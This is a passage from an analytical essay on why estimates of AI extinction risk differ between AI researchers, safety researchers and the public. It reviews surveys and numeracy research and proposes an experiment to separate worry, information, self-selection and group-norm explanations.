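In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about 7% of the participants (196 people) gave probabilities that fell as the period got longer, such as 40% within 10 years and 30% within 20. This is incoherent, because anything that happens within 10 years also happens within 20. Some of these participants probably misread the form. Grace and colleagues found seven whose answers added up to 100%, as if each figure covered a separate period. An error rate of 7% in a long online survey is compatible with high numeracy, but it shows that people who can reason well about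 probabilities don't always do so on a questionnaire.

### Do the laboratory findings apply to experts?

Ghazal and colleagues found that, in highly educated samples, the Berlin Numeracy Test predicted how well people chose between lotteries and judged a medical trial, even after allowing for education, age and gender. This counts against a possibility they raise, that numeracy stops mattering once everyone has enough of it, just as differences in reading ability predict less among people who can all read at college level.

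Those results are about skill. The best evidence about feelings is the bets effect among actuaries, who felt better about a $9 prize when it came with a 5¢ loss. High numeracy doesn't prevent this effect, but nobody has shown that the most numerate professionals feel it most strongly.

Numeracy is also unlikely to explain much of the disagreement among AI researchers if nearly all of them have a lot of it. A standard formula shows how a correlation shrinks in a group whose members are alike:

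r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation in the general population, r′ is the correlation within the group, and u is the group's spread in numeracy divided by the population's. If numeracy correlates at .30 with some reaction among the public, and researchers vary half as much in numeracy, the correlation among researchers would be about .16. A study would need about 320 researchers for an 80% chance of detecting that correlation, compared with 85 members of the public to detect the correlation of .30.

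### Do feelings affect the numbers people state?

In the experiments with jelly beans, bets and insurance, participants reacted to probabilities that the experimenters supplied. *The Causal Impact of Objective Numeracy on Judgments* (Chesney, Shoots-Reinhard and Peters, 2021) reports that training in approximate arithmetic made people's risk judgments more consistent. This is useful because the researchers changed people's numeracy instead of only measuring it. However, more consistent judgments could still be too high or too low, and the finding doesn't show whether feelings influenced them.

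Feelings could plausibly influence an estimate when someone has no figure in mind, tries out a few and picks the one that feels right. For example, 1% might seem too calm for how worried they are and 50% too alarming, so they settle on 10%. A person with clear feelings about percentages could match a number to their worry more precisely than someone to whom 10% and 30% feel much the same.

If this happens, numeracy would make estimates follow worry more closely, but it wouldn't necessarily raise them, because calm numerate people would give low figures. Apparently nobody has tested this.

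The 2023 AI Impacts survey provides some evidence that researchers' answers don't just reflect whether they feel good or bad about AI. *The inverse relation between risks and benefits* examines a common pattern in which people who see something as riskier also see it as less beneficial, possibly because both judgments come from the same overall feeling. But 64% of the survey's participants gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones, 59% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Many put substantial probability on both extremes, even though their answers had to add up to 100%. People can feel hope and dread at once, but these answers look more like uncertainty than a single feeling.

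### Has anyone measured worry alongside an estimate?

Apparently nobody has asked AI researchers both how much they worry about AI and how likely they think it is to cause human extinction. In June 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 American adults how much they worried in daily life about the negative effects of AI, and how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. After adjusting the sample to match the population, it estimated that 68% of adults worried a little or not at all. The median estimate of the probability of extinction was 15%, and the mean was 26%.

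If 68% of adults worry little and half of all adults give an estimate of 15% or more, at least 18% do both. So a high percentage doesn't require much everyday worry. Someone can believe that AI may well end humanity decades from now and rarely think about it. Rethink Priorities reported the two sets of answers separately, so we don't know whether the more worried people gave higher estimates.

It is also unclear what the public meant by 15%. In an earlier survey by the same organisation, which covered shorter time horizons and in which respondents answered in words, 66% of adults called extinction from AI "not at all likely". The most common answer in the June survey was about 1%.

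Surveys of AI researchers have measured either their worry or their probability estimates. The University College London survey asked about worries but not probabilities. Karanam reports that the small share of researchers who named existential risk was similar in universities and industry. AI Impacts asked for probabilities, and came closest to measuring worry when it asked how much concern various scenarios deserved. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that a high rating could mean respondents thought a scenario was especially likely, especially disastrous, or both. A survey would have to separate those meanings to show whether worry affects estimates.

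### Which groups give higher estimates?

Estimates differ widely between groups. The table adds two surveys from 2026 to the earlier ones. In February, 59 people at an invitation-only summit on existential risk, many of them leaders in AI safety, gave estimates and agreed to share them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a March survey of 89 people, who answered before and after a public event at Harvard University.

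| Group | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers who had thought little about the subject, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | 5% | – |
| AI researchers who had thought a lot about it, 2023 | The same | 9% | – |
| US adults, 2023 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 15% | 26% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% |
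| Harvard audience before the event, 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | 40–60% | 50.5% |
| The same audience afterwards | The same | 60–80% | 56.9% |

AI researchers gave lower figures than the public, although their question covered severe disempowerment as well as extinction. We might expect the opposite if numeracy made people more alarmed and alarm raised their estimates. But this comparison is weak because the public's answers depend so much on the survey. The college graduates surveyed alongside the 2022 forecasting tournament, for example, gave a median of only 2% for extinction from AI.

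The summit attendees' figure is high partly because most of them worked on existential risk. Their estimates ranged from 5% to 95%. One attendee put the chance of extinction itself below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility. Those who expected human-level AI sooner tended to give higher estimates (the correlation between expected year and risk was −.25). That would make sense if they were reasoning from their other beliefs about AI, but with 59 people a correlation of this size could be due to chance.

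Among the researchers surveyed in 2023, the median extinction estimate was 5% in both universities and industry. It was 10% among those who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia and 5% among those who had done them in Europe or North America. Differences in numeracy are unlikely to explain that gap, since all the researchers had published at leading AI venues.

### Do people who know more give higher estimates?

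Researchers who had thought more about smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them. Learning about the risk may have persuaded some that it is larger than they had assumed. But Grace and colleagues warn that people may also think about a risk because it already worries them.

Self-selection alone can produce a gap like this, even if reading about the risk changes nobody's estimate. Suppose 60 of 100 researchers put the risk at 5% and the other 40 put it at 15%. A quarter of the first group and half of the second then read about it. The readers are 15 people who say 5% and 20 who say 15%, so their median is 15%. The median among everyone else is 5%.

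The paper also contains a much starker comparison, which is probably a mistake. In one table, 71% of those who had thought more gave an extremely bad outcome a chance above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought less. But in another table, both groups have a median of 5% for the same outcome, so at least half of each group said 5% or less.

Self-selection can't account for the whole survey result, given the median among respondents who had thought little about the issue. According to AI Impacts, people who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates but were less likely than average to take part. A sample more representative in that respect would have produced slightly higher figures.

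In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked at knowledge more directly by asking 111 people with experience of machine learning how familiar they were with ideas from AI safety. ("P(doom)" is a common nickname for the estimated probability of existential catastrophe from AI.) One idea was instrumental convergence, which holds that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. People who knew more about it were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are "generally overstated", with a correlation of −.23. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people), 15% thought we could always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

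Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. That may be true, but familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in agreement with the statement about overstated risks. Some of that link may also exist because people who find the risk plausible are more likely to read about it. Field measured agreement with statements, not probabilities, so the results can't show how much familiarity would change an extinction estimate.

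He also asked about technical ideas in statistics and machine learning, such as Markov random fields. The most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with these. Familiarity is only a rough sign of mathematical skill, but this result doesn't support the idea that the most mathematical researchers are the most alarmed.

Participants then read one of four passages, including an emotionally vivid account of the near future of AI and a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Their views changed little whichever passage they read. This counts slightly against the idea that briefly stirring experts' emotions easily changes their opinions. But only 87 people got this far, or about 22 per passage, so Field could easily have missed a moderate effect.

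The Harvard audience changed its estimates more readily. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions after that. Afterwards, 29 people chose a higher range than before, 6 chose a lower one and 54 didn't change. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine chose a higher range and none chose a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, none chose a higher range and two chose a lower one.

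Learning new arguments would produce this pattern, because newcomers had the most to learn. Fear would too, if the newcomers were hearing about the danger for the first time and the experts had got used to it. Some people may also have felt they ought to give a higher answer after listening to Soares, one of the study's two authors. The newcomers became more confident in their estimates as well, by an average of 0.8 points on a five-point scale, but nobody asked them how they felt.

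Before the event, people who knew more about the arguments didn't give noticeably higher estimates than the others. That differs from the results of the survey of AI researchers, perhaps because nearly everyone who attended was already interested in the danger.

### Do colleagues' numbers matter?

A researcher with no firm estimate may borrow one. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists several well-known estimates. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has said 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk has given estimates as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said 25%, though for things going very badly rather than extinction in particular.

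These numbers make 10% to 25% sound like a normal range for people who are concerned about AI. They are also public statements. According to Axios, many people treated Hubinger's remark as either a public relations disaster or a way to market Anthropic before it sold shares to the public. Someone who expects this kind of reaction may give a different estimate than they would in private.

Group norms could lower estimates as well. In the 2023 survey, 55% of the researchers who answered a question about other people's concerns thought those concerns were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. A high figure might seem naive to those researchers, and a very low one might seem complacent at a summit on existential risk. Most of the safety researchers in Field's survey came from a single fellowship, so their similar answers could reflect shared training, shared social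 pressure or the reasons they applied. None of these surveys compared people's public statements with their private ones.

### Are researchers defending views they already hold?

People who are good with numbers might also be better at defending what they already believe. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested this by showing Americans the results of a fictional study. Some read that the study was about a skin cream, and others that it was about gun control.

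*Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives an example with similar numbers. Crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75. It rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. Many people compare 223 with 107 and conclude that gun control increases crime. The right comparison is between the proportions of cities where crime rose:

with gun control: 223 / (223 + 75) ≈ 75%

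without gun control: 107 / (107 + 21) ≈ 84%.

In this example, crime rose less often in cities with gun control. Kahan and colleagues varied which conclusion the data supported, so the right answer suited some participants' politics and not others'.

More numerate participants interpreted the skin cream data more accurately. With the gun control data, they did better only when the right answer suited their politics. Kahan and colleagues found that the most numerate liberals and conservatives differed most in how they read the gun control data, and concluded that numerate people use their skill selectively to protect the views of their political group.

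Attempts to repeat this have mostly failed. Some researchers describe the result of *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) as a failure to replicate. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand class it as mixed, along with two other attempts, in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023). They also list six failures and one success, in Australia.

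The original researchers had argued that a fair test needs a large sample of typical Americans. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 adults from a nationally representative panel, about twice as many as in the original study, and tested five political topics. Participants were 9 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics, but numeracy helped almost equally whether or not it did. On gun control, politics made a difference of 19 points among the less numerate and only 2 points among the more numerate. This is the opposite of the original finding, although the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

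Other evidence is less clear. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* reports that more numerate people were better at telling apart the results of two fictional studies, but its evidence on whether numeracy changed the influence of their attitudes was inconclusive. *The inverse relation between risks and benefits* mentions earlier work by Kahan in which numeracy predicted greater polarization over the risks of climate change and nuclear power. That polarization doesn't show that numerate people misused their skill, because those on each side may have read more of their own side's arguments.

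AI researchers, like most people, probably interpret evidence in ways that suit them. A safety researcher may want to believe that the danger justifies their career, and an engineer may want to believe that their product is harmless. These motives would push estimates further apart without raising them overall. There is little reason to think that numeracy makes the problem worse, but the experiments only asked people to read a small table. Skill might matter more when defending a view of superintelligence, where there is much less data and more room for argument.

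### What study could separate these explanations?

A good test of whether worry influences extinction estimates would change people's feelings without giving them any information about AI. Asking researchers how worried they are and comparing the answers with their estimates wouldn't be enough. People who believe that extinction is likely have good reason to worry, so worry and estimates would probably be correlated even if worry had no influence on anyone's estimate.

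An experiment could ask some participants to write about how they cope with frightening news, and others to write about an ordinary day, before they estimate the probability of extinction. In the experiment on insuring a camera, writing about coping removed the effect of an emotional description. If it also lowered extinction estimates, that would be direct evidence that feeling had raised them. Participants would also rate how strong and how clear their worry is, half before giving an estimate and half afterwards, in case the order affects their answers.

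Everyone would take a numeracy test hard enough to reveal differences between researchers. Self-ratings would be too unreliable. Ghazal and colleagues cite a study in which 70% of participants considered themselves good with numbers, but only 2% of those people answered three numeracy questions correctly.

The study could also randomly vary three other things:

- whether people answer in percentages or in odds, and which examples of other risks they see;
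- whether they first see a median of 1% from one group of forecasters, a median of 25% from another, or neither;
- whether they expect colleagues to see their answers.

Finally, participants would forecast whether certain events will happen within a year or two. Some events would be frightening, such as a serious accident caused by an AI agent, and others would be neutral, such as a model reaching a certain score on a test. If worry inflates probabilities, worried researchers should give higher figures than calm ones mainly for the frightening events, and those figures should prove too high. If worried researchers are instead better informed, their higher figures should prove more accurate.

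| Explanation | What the study would find |
|---|---|
| Worry | Writing about coping lowers estimates, and worried people overestimate frightening events |
| Information | A balanced technical briefing changes estimates, the change lasts for months, and better-informed people forecast AI more accurately |
| Self-selection | New students' estimates predict who goes into AI safety, and change little once they have |
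| Group norms | Estimates move towards colleagues' figures, especially when colleagues will see them |
| Defence of existing views | People accept evidence that supports their earlier estimate and find fault with equally good evidence against it |

More than one of these explanations could be true. Testing self-selection would take years, because researchers would have to follow students from before they choose a speciality, but a single survey with a follow-up could test most of the others.

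Such a survey would need to be fairly large. Suppose worry correlates with extinction estimates at .40 among the more numerate half of researchers and at .20 among the less numerate half, as it might if numerate people match numbers to their feelings more precisely. The survey would then need about 650 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AI Impacts recruited more than four times that many in 2023.
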